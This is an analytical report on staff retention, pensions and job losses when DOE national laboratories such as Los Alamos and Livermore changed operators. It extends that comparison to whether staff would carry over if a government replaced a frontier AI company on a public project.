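The incentive to retire before the changeover is strongest for people who are already 60, because the age factor stops rising at that age. A 60-year-old with the same pay and service could draw $90,000 a year immediately. Another year in TCP1 would add 2.5% × $120,000, or $3,000, to the annual pension, but the employee would give up $90,000 in pension payments and $13,800 in company contributions. Recovering that $103,800 at $3,000 a year would take about 35 years.

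Employees could retire and continue working full time only at the changeover. An employee who transferred to TCP1 at 58 could not do the same at 60, because the company would suspend the pension.

The laboratory is much better off when a retiree joins TCP2 than when one leaves, because the expertise stays on site. But the retiree has less reason to stay for long than a colleague in TCP1. A 58-year-old in TCP1 loses a large pension increase by leaving before 60, whereas the retiree has a secure income and can leave at any time without reducing it. Rehiring retirees may therefore delay a loss of expertise without preventing it.

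### What else was at stake

UCRP also let some members take their pension as a single lump sum. If $1 of annual pension costs $15, a pension of $79,920 is worth about $1.2 million. TCP1 paid its ordinary pensions only as monthly income, so an employee who wanted the cash had a reason not to transfer. But a lump sum leaves the retiree to bear the risk of poor investment returns or of outliving the money. At Los Alamos, employees who took one and joined TCP2 also lost the right to buy retiree health cover through the laboratory, even if they paid the full premium.

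Inflation was another concern. UCRP pensions rose with the cost of living, but a private employer does not have to offer this. At 3 per cent annual inflation, a fixed pension loses about 45 per cent of its buying power in 20 years.

TCP1 partly protected pensions against inflation. The basic increase matched inflation up to an average of 2 per cent a year since retirement. In a year when inflation exceeded 4 per cent, the plan added three quarters of the excess, up to 4 percentage points. With inflation at a steady 3 per cent, pensions would rise by 2 per cent a year and lose about 18 per cent of their buying power over 20 years. If inflation jumped to 8 per cent, the increase would be 2% + 75% × (8% − 4%), or 5 per cent.

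Anyone who retired in 2005 had to decide before the company proposed any of these terms.

A smaller group of long-serving employees had opted out of Social Security while they worked for the university and had to start paying into it when they joined the private company. Together with Medicare, this came to about $7,600 a year on a salary of $120,000. Those close to retirement might never work long enough to qualify for benefits. Under its *Social Security / Medicare Payments Reimbursement Program*, LANS promised to refund these taxes to TCP1 members who retired without qualifying. The offer did not extend to TCP2, which made retiring and rejoining less attractive for this group.

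Employees who transferred also risked the company changing the terms for future service. Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to reassure them that earlier contract changes at other nuclear weapons sites had not led to significant cuts for employees who had already qualified for a pension. It also said the company had no plans to make members contribute.

At Livermore, the successor, LLNS, began deducting 5 per cent of members' pay in June 2012 and raised this to 7 per cent a year later (LLNS 2020). On a salary of $120,000, the higher rate costs $8,400 a year. People who had retired in 2007 avoided the charge, but many who transferred near the end of their careers probably did too, because they retired before it began.

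### Retirements at Los Alamos

Retirements at Los Alamos began to rise well before the changeover. The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported that 3 per cent of the workforce retired in fiscal 2003 and 3.1 per cent in 2004. Shortly before bids for the contract were due in July 2005, 178 employees had declared their retirement that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending.

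James Rickman, a laboratory spokesman, said retirements in 2005 could be 90 per cent higher than in the previous year. On that basis, about 250 people retired in 2004, and the 476 in 2005 would be about 5.9 per cent of the workforce. Some of the pending retirements may not have gone ahead. University leaders and members of Congress visited the laboratory to urge people to wait until they knew who had won the contract.

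The employees who retired in 2005 probably did leave, at least at first. The university was still the operator, so they could not retire from it and join a successor the next day. They also gave up their hiring preference, since they were no longer incumbent employees when the successor made its offers. Rickman was concerned that less experienced people would take over their projects. They were also hard to replace, because cuts to the nuclear weapons budget had led the laboratory to limit outside hiring by January 2006.

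By mid-May 2006, about 95 per cent of employees had responded to the successor's job offers. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006), which summarised a report in the San Jose Mercury News, treated this as a sign that earlier fears had been wrong. But the 95 per cent could include employees who declined, and anyone who might want a job had a strong reason to reply before the deadline. Even a count of acceptances would not show how many employees retired, because those who planned to retire and join TCP2 would have accepted. If the company made about 8,000 offers, about 400 people had not responded, some of whom may have been late.

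There appears to be no public count of how many people finally accepted, how many retired at the changeover, or how many of those retirees worked for the successor. The best available evidence comes from the university's pension records. The Segal Company's *University of California Retirement Plan Actuarial Valuation Report* (2006) gave the number of people drawing a pension across the whole university, but not the number of Los Alamos employees who had retired.

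The table shows those figures alongside age data for the Los Alamos workforce from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory 2006 Illness and Injury Surveillance Report*. The pension figures are for years ending on July 1 and include disabled members and survivors.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos staff who retired | 3% | 3.1% | 5.9% if all pending retirements went ahead | No public figure |
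| Men at Los Alamos aged 50 or over | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Women at Los Alamos aged 50 or over | 25.2% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Net increase in people receiving UCRP benefits, whole university | 1,702 | 1,871 | 1,739 | 3,965 |

In the year of the changeover, the number of people receiving UCRP benefits rose by about 2,200 more than the average annual increase over the previous three years. Retirements at Los Alamos are the most likely cause. Total benefits grew by 18.4 per cent, almost twice as fast as the number of recipients. Cost-of-living increases explain part of this difference, but it also suggests that the new retirees had unusually large pensions, as long-serving laboratory staff would. The figure of 2,200 is only a rough estimate of the extra retirements at Los Alamos, because retirements elsewhere in the university could also have risen and people who took a lump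 sum would probably not be counted.

The share of Los Alamos staff aged 50 or over rose by more than three percentage points among both men and women. The Department of Energy counted 3,074 workers in that age group in 2006, out of 9,380. If anything like 2,200 older employees had left the site, the share should have fallen sharply, so the increase suggests that many of the people who retired from the university kept working at Los Alamos. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 2006 count may include some people who left during the year.

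### Retirements at Livermore

Livermore employees showed a similar interest in retirement a year later. By early May 2007, more than 500 people had attended half-day sessions for employees considering retirement that year. Attendees received an estimate of their university pension and instructions on how to apply. To meet demand, the laboratory brought in counsellors from university campuses, raising the total to ten.

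These figures show more than casual curiosity, since the laboratory asked people to attend no more than 90 days before they expected to retire. But they do not count retirements, because some attendees may have been spouses or partners, whom employees could register, and some employees may have decided to stay after seeing their estimates. The laboratory planned more sessions for July and August, so final attendance was probably higher. Without attendance figures for an ordinary year, it is hard to know how unusual 500 was.

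The number of people who left Livermore because of the changeover is also missing from the public record. When the university calculated how to divide the pension plan, it counted about 700 fewer working members there than it had in July 2007. Some of the 700 may have retired over the summer, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same people. The number who did not transfer their pensions does not show how many left either, because many of them could have kept working at the laboratory under TCP2.

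### Explanations other than the pension

An ageing workforce explains why so many people were able to retire, but not why retirements rose when they did. About a third of Los Alamos staff were 50 or over in 2006, old enough to draw a pension if they had enough service, and that share had changed little since 2003. It dipped in 2005, which may partly reflect the retirements, but the proportion of workers under 30 also jumped that year, perhaps because the survey included more students. Ageing normally raises retirements gradually, whereas retirements at Los Alamos appear to have nearly doubled in a single year.

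Anger at the laboratory's management is a more serious alternative explanation for the retirements. In July 2004, the director, George "Pete" Nanos, stopped all work at Los Alamos after two classified disks went missing and a laser injured an intern's eye. The shutdown lasted nearly seven months, and Nanos blamed a few "cowboy" scientists. When Nanos resigned in May 2005, Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future* reported that many scientists were delighted but that many might still retire early.

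The timing fits this explanation for 2005. DOE announced in 2003 that it would open the contract to competition, yet the retirement rate barely changed in 2004 and rose only after the shutdown. Rickman instead blamed the competition, saying that employees had told the laboratory they were interested in retiring because of uncertainty about the contract. This is direct evidence, but a laboratory spokesman had reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame the laboratory's managers. Both causes probably contributed, since the shutdown ended only months before bidders had to submit their offers.

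The shutdown is a less convincing explanation for 2006, because Nanos had been gone for a year when the number of university pensioners jumped. It also cannot explain the interest in retirement at Livermore, where staff had not been through the Los Alamos shutdown.

Some employees may have retired because they feared the new managers. At Los Alamos, the successor named its leadership team in January 2006, too late to affect the retirements of mid-2005, although people could have worried about new managers before knowing who they would be. At Livermore, more than 500 people had attended the retirement sessions before staff knew which company would take over. The existing director, George Miller, then led the new company, so staff who waited kept a familiar leader.

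Only a count of rehired retirees could settle which explanation is right. Someone who retired to secure a university pension could still be happy to work for the successor, but someone who retired to get away from its managers would have no reason to join TCP2. If most of the 2006 retirees came back the next day, the pension was probably the main reason they retired. The rise in the share of older workers points to the pension, but isn't conclusive.

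Employees were worried about their benefits. In January 2006, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that pensions and benefits dominated the questions staff submitted to its transition website. The evidence supports the pension as a major cause of the 2006 retirements, but the rise in 2005 had at least one other plausible cause.

### Changeovers that kept the pension plan

If the pension explanation is right, retirements should rise much less when the successor takes over the existing plan. Three later changeovers could test this.

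At Los Alamos in 2018, Triad took over the TCP1 pension plan, so members did not have to choose between plans or move the pension they had earned. Because the same plan covered people before and after the changeover, retiring and rejoining would have lost its appeal if Triad kept the rule that suspends a returning retiree's pension.

The new contractor at Pantex in 2024 had to take over the existing retirement plans. Consolidated Nuclear Security (2018), the previous operator, listed separate defined-benefit plans for non-union staff, members of the Metal Trades Council and guards.

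Fermilab's operator changed in January 2025. The laboratory's *Clause H.21* requires the contractor to take over the existing pension and other benefit plans, or provide comparable ones, and to carry over employees' service credit. Under these terms, an employee gains no pension advantage by retiring just before a changeover.

None of the three appears to have a public count of retirements around the changeover, so whether retirements rose less than at Los Alamos in 2006 is unknown. DOE's operators could answer this from their payroll and pension records. They would need to compare retirements in the year before each changeover with those in earlier years, and to record how many retirees went to work for the successor.

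The comparison would also have to account for age. TCP1 has been closed to new employees since 2006, so by 2018 all its members had at least 12 years of service, and many were close to 60. A high retirement rate among them could be normal. The useful comparison is between people of the same age and length of service, in years with and without a changeover.

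## Staffing and job losses after a changeover

The successor's duty to offer jobs applies when it takes over and does not fix the size of the workforce afterwards. Carryover is the share of incumbent employees who start work for the successor on its first day. Retention is the share of those people who are still there some years later. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, 980 of them join the successor, and 8 per cent of the remaining original staff leave each year. Carryover is 98 per cent, but after five years only about 646 of the original staff are still there. If the laboratory also has 400 newer employees by then, its headcount is 1,046 and it appears to have grown.

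### Livermore's job cuts in 2008

A high share of Livermore's staff carried over to the new contractor, but large job losses followed. George Miller of LLNS told staff in May 2007 that he had no plans for layoffs. That July, an employee asked about a rumour that LLNS would cut a tenth of the workforce before it took charge on October 1. LLNS said the rumour was false, according to a transcript that a reader later posted on a staff blog. The job cuts began about three months after the takeover.

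| 2008 | Who left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January | Temporary and support staff whom LLNS laid off | About 500 |
| March | Permanent staff who took a buyout | 215 |
| May | Permanent staff whom LLNS laid off | 440 |
| By the end of June (planned) | Staff on flexible-term appointments | About 100 |

In February, LLNS offered buyouts to about 3,000 permanent employees, and about 7 per cent accepted. *More than 500 to be laid off from Livermore Lab* (Mason, 2008) reported that LLNS announced in April that it would lay off up to 535 of the rest. Livermore had not laid off permanent staff for 35 years.

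The 440 people who lost their jobs in May included 164 scientists and engineers, 110 of whom had worked at the laboratory for more than ten years, according to *Livermore Lab laying off 440* (Mason, 2008). The others included financial analysts, technicians and administrative assistants. LLNS decided which scientists and engineers to lay off based on the skills it expected to need, and used seniority to decide for everyone else.

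Each laid-off employee received 30 days' pay, then severance of one week's pay for each year of service (up to 26 weeks), and a year of medical benefits. The experienced scientists could stay on the payroll for three more months if they did unclassified work outside the laboratory's fence or at home. The layoffs later led to the Andrews lawsuit.

Mason put the workforce at about 6,600 after the cuts, down from more than 8,000 less than two years earlier. The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper at UC San Diego, reported a larger fall, from about 8,800 to 6,800. The steps in the table account for about 1,255 jobs. Ordinary departures probably explain much of the remaining decline.

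### Added costs and federal cuts

LLNS blamed a $280 million budget gap, but the two newspapers broke down that sum differently. In April, Mason wrote that LLNS had expected the changeover to add $80 million to its costs, but that the figure had grown to $280 million. The reasons were the loss of the university's tax exemption, higher retirement and health costs, and a rise in the annual management fee from $8 million to $46 million. Inflation and federal budget cuts had made the problem worse.

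A month later Lynda Seaver, a laboratory spokeswoman, told the UCSD Guardian that the $280 million included the federal cut. Congress had approved $100 million less than the year before. Seaver's account is more useful because it comes directly from the laboratory and gives the size of the cut. At most $180 million can then be attributed to the changeover, and part of that was inflation and medical costs that the university would also have faced. The new contract accounted for all of the $38 million increase in the fee.

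A rough calculation suggests that if the university had stayed, it could perhaps have absorbed the federal cut without laying off any permanent employees. If 1,255 job cuts closed a gap of $280 million, each saved about $223,000, and closing the university's gap of $100 million would have required about 450. The cuts to temporary and support staff, together with the buyouts, came to about 815. The calculation assumes that every job saved the same amount, but temporary staff probably cost less than average, so the true number would be higher than 450. Even so, permanent employees probably lost their jobs because of the private operator's added costs.

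### The restructuring rules

Livermore's job cuts came under Section 3161 of the 1993 defence authorisation act, which covers workforce changes at DOE's defence nuclear sites. Officials explained how the section worked in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Workforce Restructuring Plan Response to Public Comment*, their replies to questions about a draft plan for the site.

Under the law, staff should have 120 days' notice of a restructuring. The officials called this a goal rather than a requirement, and said the law provided no remedy if the notice was shorter. They counted the 120 days from October 21, 2007, when they posted the draft plan, so the period ended on February 18, 2008. But the draft described a restructuring only as possible. On April 15, about five weeks before the first people left, permanent staff learned that layoffs were certain.

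The plan covered only permanent employees, whom the laboratory called "career indefinite". The temporary staff who lost their jobs in January had no rights under it, and neither did employees on flexible-term appointments. The flexible-term employees also got no preference for vacancies at other DOE sites, because their jobs had an end date.

For permanent staff, the plan set an order of steps:

- LLNS had to update its inventory of the skills at the site and compare it with the skills it needed.
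- It had to consider alternatives, such as releasing contractors and flexible-term employees.
- Any buyout had to come before compulsory layoffs, and LLNS could refuse one to people with critical skills.
- It had to try to avoid refilling the jobs it eliminated.

Stricter notice and approval rules applied once the site cut more than 100 employees in any 12 months. None of these rules capped layoffs. NNSA approved up to 535, and LLNS stopped at 440 because its managers decided flexible-term staff would be easier to cut. Sue Byers, president of a local union of scientists and engineers, had asked in April why permanent employees were taking such a large share of the cuts while flexible-term and contract workers still had jobs.

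### Los Alamos after 2006

Los Alamos faced a similar cost increase a year earlier and tried to avoid layoffs. On July 21, 2006, seven weeks after the new company took charge, its director, Michael Anastasio, told managers in a memo that added costs would total roughly $200 million in the next fiscal year. He attributed the increase to pay, benefits, New Mexico's gross receipts tax and the management fee, among other items. The blog LANL: The Real Story (2006) published the memo.

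The sum was close to 10 per cent of Los Alamos's budget. Livermore had also faced a large federal cut, but Anastasio expected federal funding at Los Alamos to stay flat. Los Alamos is therefore clearer evidence that replacing a university with a private company raised costs.

Anastasio cut overhead spending targets by 10 per cent and planned to control staff numbers through limited hiring and attrition. At the time, two of the company's owners were preparing a bid for Livermore. An anonymous commenter on the blog predicted that the company would delay layoffs at Los Alamos until that competition ended. This motive is plausible, but the comment is not evidence that the bid affected the decision.

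Limiting hiring protected the permanent staff but hurt others. Local businesses reported a sharp fall in work from the laboratory, and a development official in Los Alamos described a memo from the subcontractor KSL that showed 72 upcoming layoffs. The operator's headcount does not include these workers.

Fewer postdocs also got permanent technical jobs after the changeover. About half of the laboratory's new permanent technical staff had been postdocs there, according to the Los Alamos Postdoc Association's *Recent Postdoc to TSM Conversion Statistics*. From October 2004 to May 2006, an average of 7.0 postdocs a month moved into these jobs. In the first year under the new operator, the average was 2.4. About 29 postdocs made the move that year, compared with 84 at the old rate.

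The chemistry division saw little change. The earlier figure may also include people who hurried to get a permanent job before June 2006, since later hires could not join the pension plan. But a drop of two thirds is too large to dismiss. The association suggested telling new postdocs that many of them would stay two or three years with little chance of a permanent job. A laboratory can keep nearly all its staff through a changeover and still lose many of their likely replacements.

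In 2012, Los Alamos offered up to 39 weeks' salary as severance to permanent staff who volunteered to leave, excluding some essential areas. It aimed to cut 400 to 800 of about 7,600 people, and 557 left, or about 7 per cent. They included 258 people in professional jobs such as finance and information technology, 152 in research and development, and 74 managers. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Releases Voluntary Separation Program Results* attributed the offer to flat or lower federal budgets.

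The changeover had happened six years earlier, so it was at most an indirect cause of the job losses. But the private operator's higher costs persisted, and they left less money for salaries when budgets stopped growing.

### Y-12 and Pantex

NNSA replaced the operators of Y-12 and Pantex partly to save money, so the plan included job cuts from the start. In January 2013, NNSA officials said the successor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, expected to offer jobs to more than 95 per cent of current employees, Oak Ridge Today reported. The company had promised to save $3.27 billion over ten years, partly by merging duplicate departments such as finance and human resources. Protests from a losing bidder helped delay the takeover from May 2013 to July 2014.

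Most of the early reductions took place before the successor's first day. NNSA told the outgoing operators to run a voluntary layoff programme based on the successor's staffing plan and open only to people in selected jobs (ExchangeMonitor, *Voluntary Layoff Programs Set for Y-12, Pantex*, 2014). The target was about 170 jobs out of roughly 7,900 (Huotari, *Y-12, Pantex workforce reductions could total about 170 jobs*, 2014).

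About 130 people left this way. ExchangeMonitor's *70 Incumbent Employees Turn Down Job Offers from CNS* (2014) reported that another 70, including 50 at Y-12, turned down the successor's job offers. The two groups made up about 2.5 per cent of the workforce, which suggests that around 97 or 98 per cent carried over. On the day it took over, the successor said it had brought 7,800 employees on board.

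GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2020), an audit of the promised savings, reports that the company eliminated 270 positions in fiscal 2014, which ended three months after it took charge. That figure probably includes many of the jobs people had given up before the takeover.

By the end of fiscal 2018, NNSA had verified savings of about $515 million, compared with the $640 million the company had planned. Nearly two thirds came from labour, including eliminated jobs, and nearly a quarter from benefits. The total is cumulative, so eliminating a $100,000-a-year job at the start of fiscal 2015 and never refilling it counted as $400,000 by the end of fiscal 2018. Counting each saving only once gives about $170 million, of which only $17 million came from merging the management of the two plants.

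The contract rewarded the company for cutting jobs. The company generally kept about 35 per cent of verified savings for a limited period and had earned about $78 million by 2018. It received no share of savings from employee benefits, but DOE limited the value of those benefits, which gave the company another reason to reduce them.

The benefit cuts took effect on January 1, 2015, six months after the takeover. Employees paid more towards their health care and pensions. Retirees were also affected, and Oak Ridge Today (2014) reported that Y-12 retirees protested against, among other things, a requirement to use a mail-order pharmacy. In March, more than 400 Pantex employees met health plan representatives to sort out problems with their cover, according to Pantex's *CNS addresses employees’ benefits concerns*. Benefits that seem acceptable at the time of a job offer can therefore change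 within months.

By 2017 the company had lowered its ten-year savings target to $2.9 billion, mainly because NNSA had dropped a plan to add work at Savannah River. In 2020 the company reported about $758 million in confirmed savings, according to a statement quoted by ExchangeMonitor. That was roughly a quarter of the new target, with about four years left if the contract ran to its maximum length.

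The company eliminated hundreds of positions, but the workforce later grew. The two plants had more than 9,000 employees by 2020, including construction workers, and 11,697 in fiscal 2022. The 2022 figure is about 50 per cent more than the company took on in 2014, though the counts may not cover exactly the same groups. NNSA needed more people to modernise nuclear weapons and build a new uranium plant.

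### Attrition in ordinary years

Staff also leave when the operator stays the same. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a review of recruitment and retention, covered seven weapons sites with about 55,000 contractor employees. Annual attrition ranged from 5.3 per cent to over 12 per cent between fiscal 2018 and 2023, and was around 8 per cent in 2023. Retirements made up a quarter to more than half of departures, depending on the site.

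Attrition was highest in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when none of these sites changed operator. The main explanations were the pandemic and a strong job market. NNSA officials credited the later drop to the extra pay rises they had allowed in 2022, but attrition also fell in government and industry in 2023, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway.

About 200 people left through the voluntary programme or refused an offer during the Y-12 and Pantex changeover. At 8 per cent attrition, an operator might expect to lose more people than that across the two sites in half a year. The comparison excludes people who retired or resigned separately before the takeover.

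Temporary staff leave at a much higher rate than other staff. When one operator included them, its reported attrition rate more than doubled, to about 25 per cent a year. A rate that covers only permanent and fixed-term employees would therefore exclude many of the people who are easiest to cut after a changeover.

There appears to be no current public figure for how many of these workers could retire. In 2005, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reported that about 37 per cent of those with critical skills were at or near retirement age. That figure is a poor guide to the present because many of them will have left since and large-scale hiring has changed the workforce.

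NNSA also has limited knowledge of its future staffing needs. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) reported that operators had estimated they would need an extra $1.2 billion a year over 20 years for scientific and engineering staff. NNSA considered the estimates unreliable and had no plans to analyse them further.

### Rare knowledge and the missing comparison

A headcount gives every employee equal weight, including those who are hard to replace. Suppose only five of a laboratory's 1,000 employees know how to diagnose faults in an ageing weapon component. If 20 people leave, including four of those five, the laboratory keeps 98 per cent of its staff but loses 80 per cent of the people with that skill. The headcount would be the same if all 20 had worked in purchasing.

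After the Livermore layoffs, an anonymous commenter posted a rough tally by occupation that included 36 physicists and 44 computer scientists. The tally is unreliable because it lists at least 181 scientists and engineers, more than the 164 that the laboratory reported. Even an accurate count by occupation would not show whether any of the physicists was the last person who understood a particular experiment.

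The most helpful information would come from exit surveys, in which departing employees explain why they are leaving, but GAO found in 2024 that NNSA had not asked operators for the results. After the Y-12 and Pantex competition, NNSA told Congress that the plants' work had not been disrupted or delayed. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015), a review of that claim, found that officials had relied largely on informal discussions with knowledgeable colleagues. Those colleagues may have been right, but they would have noticed a missed delivery more easily than the loss of a skill that the plant would not need for another five years.

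It is also hard to know how many jobs would have disappeared without a changeover. NNSA officials said in 2013 that the weapons complex had lost about 9,000 workers between 2008 and 2012, about 85 per cent of them through voluntary departures. At most about 2,000 of those losses were at Livermore, so thousands were at other sites. A fall in staff after a changeover may therefore be part of a wider decline, and a fair test would compare the site with similar ones that kept their operators.

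## National laboratory staff and frontier AI staff compared

When a national laboratory changes operator, an employee who wants to go on doing the same work usually has to do it for the successor. Four conditions bring this about:

- The work stays at a site that the government owns.
- The outgoing operator has little other work for the staff.
- The successor can match their pay and benefits, because the government reimburses the cost.
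- Few other employers compete for the same skills.

The outgoing operator of a national laboratory has difficulty keeping its staff because the government owns the site and the operator lacks other work for them. The new operator matches their pay and few other employers compete for them, so it is also hard for anyone else to hire them. Almost none of these conditions hold for a frontier AI company, a private firm that trains the most capable AI models with its own staff. If a government ended such a company's contract to run a public project, it would probably lose most of the staff unless it had designed the project to keep them.

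### How well the laboratories meet the conditions

DOE owns the sites, and much of the work cannot move. Los Alamos scientists who handle plutonium need facilities that very few places have and no private company could easily build. Site ownership matters less to the laboratory's accountants and programmers, who could work almost anywhere.

A company whose only contract is to run the laboratory has no other work to give its staff. This is less clearly true of a university, which could in principle place laboratory staff on its campuses.

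Reimbursement allows a successor to match pay but does not guarantee that it will. At Livermore in 2007, DOE's limit on the value of benefits led the successor to offer less than the university had.

Competition for skills varies most. A nuclear weapon designer can work at only a few American sites, all funded by NNSA. Software engineers and project managers have many more places to work. Attrition at NNSA's sites was highest when the job market was strong.

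About 97 or 98 per cent of staff carried over at Y-12 and Pantex in 2014, even though none of the conditions holds for every employee. High carryover seems to require only that most people find it harder to leave their jobs than to stay under a new employer.

### Why the university's employees moved

Los Alamos seems to contradict part of this argument. Before 2006 the University of California employed the laboratory's staff, although it noted that they were its employees only "as long as the Prime UC/DOE contract is in place". If people stay with the organisation that employs them, many should have stayed with the university when the contract changed hands.

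Most of the laboratory's staff moved to the new operator, and about 6,600 transferred their earned pensions to its plan. If the operator made about 8,000 job offers, at least 80 per cent of the staff accepted. The true share was higher because some joined without moving their pensions.

The university had few other jobs to offer them. A campus chemistry department could not employ hundreds of weapons scientists, and the campuses were in California, hundreds of miles from Los Alamos. Livermore, which the university ran for another sixteen months, might have taken a few.

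The university also part-owned the successor, so staff who moved to the new company were not joining a rival. The Los Alamos transition therefore provides little evidence of how staff behave when the old and new employers compete.

If the university had owned a second weapons laboratory in Santa Fe, with modern equipment and vacancies at the same pay, many of the scientists would probably have gone there, and DOE would have kept its buildings without the people who knew how to use them. Whether staff stay therefore depends less on whether the outgoing operator employs them than on whether it has other work and facilities for them. A frontier AI company usually has both.

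### Who owns the computers and the models

Frontier AI research depends on very large data centres, but the company that uses them may not own them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By June 30 it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

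Anthropic's main computing suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has also agreed to use up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that it is also arranging data centres of its own, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will secure the land and power for these centres and manage them, and Anthropic will pay the partners $125.2 billion over five-year leases.

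Laboratory operators and AI companies that rent their computers both work with equipment they do not own. A laboratory operator loses the use of that equipment when its government contract ends. An AI company that loses a government contract keeps its leases, so its staff can go on using the same computers to serve commercial customers.

A government could rent computers for a successor, possibly from the same suppliers, but it would need a very large budget. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. That annual rate is about 61 per cent of the $36.7 billion DOE committed to all 24 of its management-and-operating contracts in fiscal 2023.

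The company's own property is mainly its models and software. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it behaves, and a successor without them would have to train a new model. The successor would also need the tools around the model. Forlini reported that Anthropic spent years building the software that divides its work among different suppliers' chips.

Unlike a laboratory building, a model's weights can be copied, so two organisations can hold identical versions. A contract could give the government a copy for the successor to start from, but the outgoing company might still have the original, computers to run it and researchers who know how it works. Staff would therefore not have the same reason to move to the successor as they would if it had the only plutonium facility.

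### Pay and shares

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. Its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offering price, the options were worth about $80 each, or roughly $144 billion in total, and the other awards were worth roughly $91 billion.

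The total of $235 billion is close to the $232 billion estimate used in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Fore (2026) divided that estimate among 5,300 employees to get about $44 million each. A Los Alamos pension of $79,920 a year is worth much less, about $1.2 million in the earlier example.

The average is misleading because early employees hold much more than recent ones. Cameron cited estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the staff below that level. Some of the shares may also belong to former employees.

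A successor would have to match only part of the $44 million, because employees who change employer keep the shares they have already earned, just as laboratory staff keep an earned pension. They give up only the shares they would have earned by staying. If an engineer has a salary of $400,000 and would earn another $8 million in shares over the next four years, the successor would need to offer $2.4 million a year to match both.

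Federal rules make it difficult for a successor contractor to match frontier AI pay. In 2025, agencies could reimburse a contractor for at most about $670,000 of an employee's annual pay, although they could make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. Laboratory salaries seldom come near that limit. Procurement rules have also long barred contractors from billing the government for pay that depends on their share price. A successor with money from outside the contract could cover the difference itself, but a company with no other business would have none.

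The IPO also makes it easier for Anthropic's staff to leave for reasons unrelated to any contract. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million in the bank can turn down the successor's job offer without first finding another job. Palazzolo raised the possibility of large-scale departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, but it is too early to know whether they will happen.

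### Non-compete law and individual departures

California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, bans and voids most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave. There are exceptions, such as one for an owner who sells a business. Since 2024 the law has also covered agreements signed in other states. Employees must still protect their former employer's trade secrets.

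California's ban on noncompete agreements would help a successor, because the outgoing company could not stop its engineers from joining the successor the next day. The ban would help every other AI company just as much. Livermore is also in California, so the ban does not by itself explain why laboratory staff stay when the contractor changes. It matters more in AI because many competing employers want the same people.

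In June 2025, Meta announced 11 hires, seven of them from OpenAI, for a new group working on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Two other researchers who joined Meta that summer returned to OpenAI within about a month, so large pay offers did not retain everyone who accepted them.

Google lost several well-known researchers in 2026. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left within 48 hours of each other in June, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the next trading day. David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees, had already left to found a company. In August, *谷歌AI大地震*, published by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reported that Google had lost four core AI scientists in 24 hours.

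Shazeer's case shows that even a large payment may not keep a researcher for long. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from his company, Character.ai, in a deal that also brought him back to Google. He stayed less than two years. Researchers have left other AI companies too. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the Anthropic team that does the first stage of model training, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).

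These cases show that leading researchers can move quickly, but they don't show the overall attrition rate, because journalists cover departing Nobel laureates and not the thousands of engineers who stay. NNSA's sites lose about 8 per cent of their staff each year, and ordinary AI employees could be leaving at a similar rate. Unlike laboratory staff, however, an AI researcher who leaves can often do nearly the same work elsewhere the following week.

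### OpenAI in November 2023

The staff of a frontier AI company once nearly moved to another employer together. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft had said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research group. OpenAI employees then threatened in a letter to the board to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both back.

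More than 700 of about 770 employees, over 90 per cent, signed the letter. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Within days, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board, and the mass move never happened.

The letter therefore shows that staff threatened to leave, but some who signed it might have stayed. A planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion gave them a strong reason to want the company restored. Colleagues may also have pressured one another to sign.

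The threat was still believable because Microsoft could offer most of what a DOE successor offers. OpenAI already trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The staff could have continued similar work with the same equipment at the same pay. So a frontier AI workforce might carry over almost completely within days if the new employer had the equipment, technology rights and matching pay ready.

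In the 2006 DOE changeover at Los Alamos, the successor brought in new leaders and expected the staff to stay, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their old leader out. A government that ended a contract because it had lost confidence in a company's managers could not assume that the researchers would agree.

### Windsurf in July 2025

Windsurf, which made an AI tool for writing software, had about 250 employees, far fewer than a frontier AI company. Two buyers divided its staff in a single weekend. An agreement to sell Windsurf to OpenAI for about $3 billion had lapsed, and on Friday, July 11, 2025, Google hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers, about 40 people in all. The $2.4 billion deal gave Google a licence to use Windsurf's technology but no ownership of the company.

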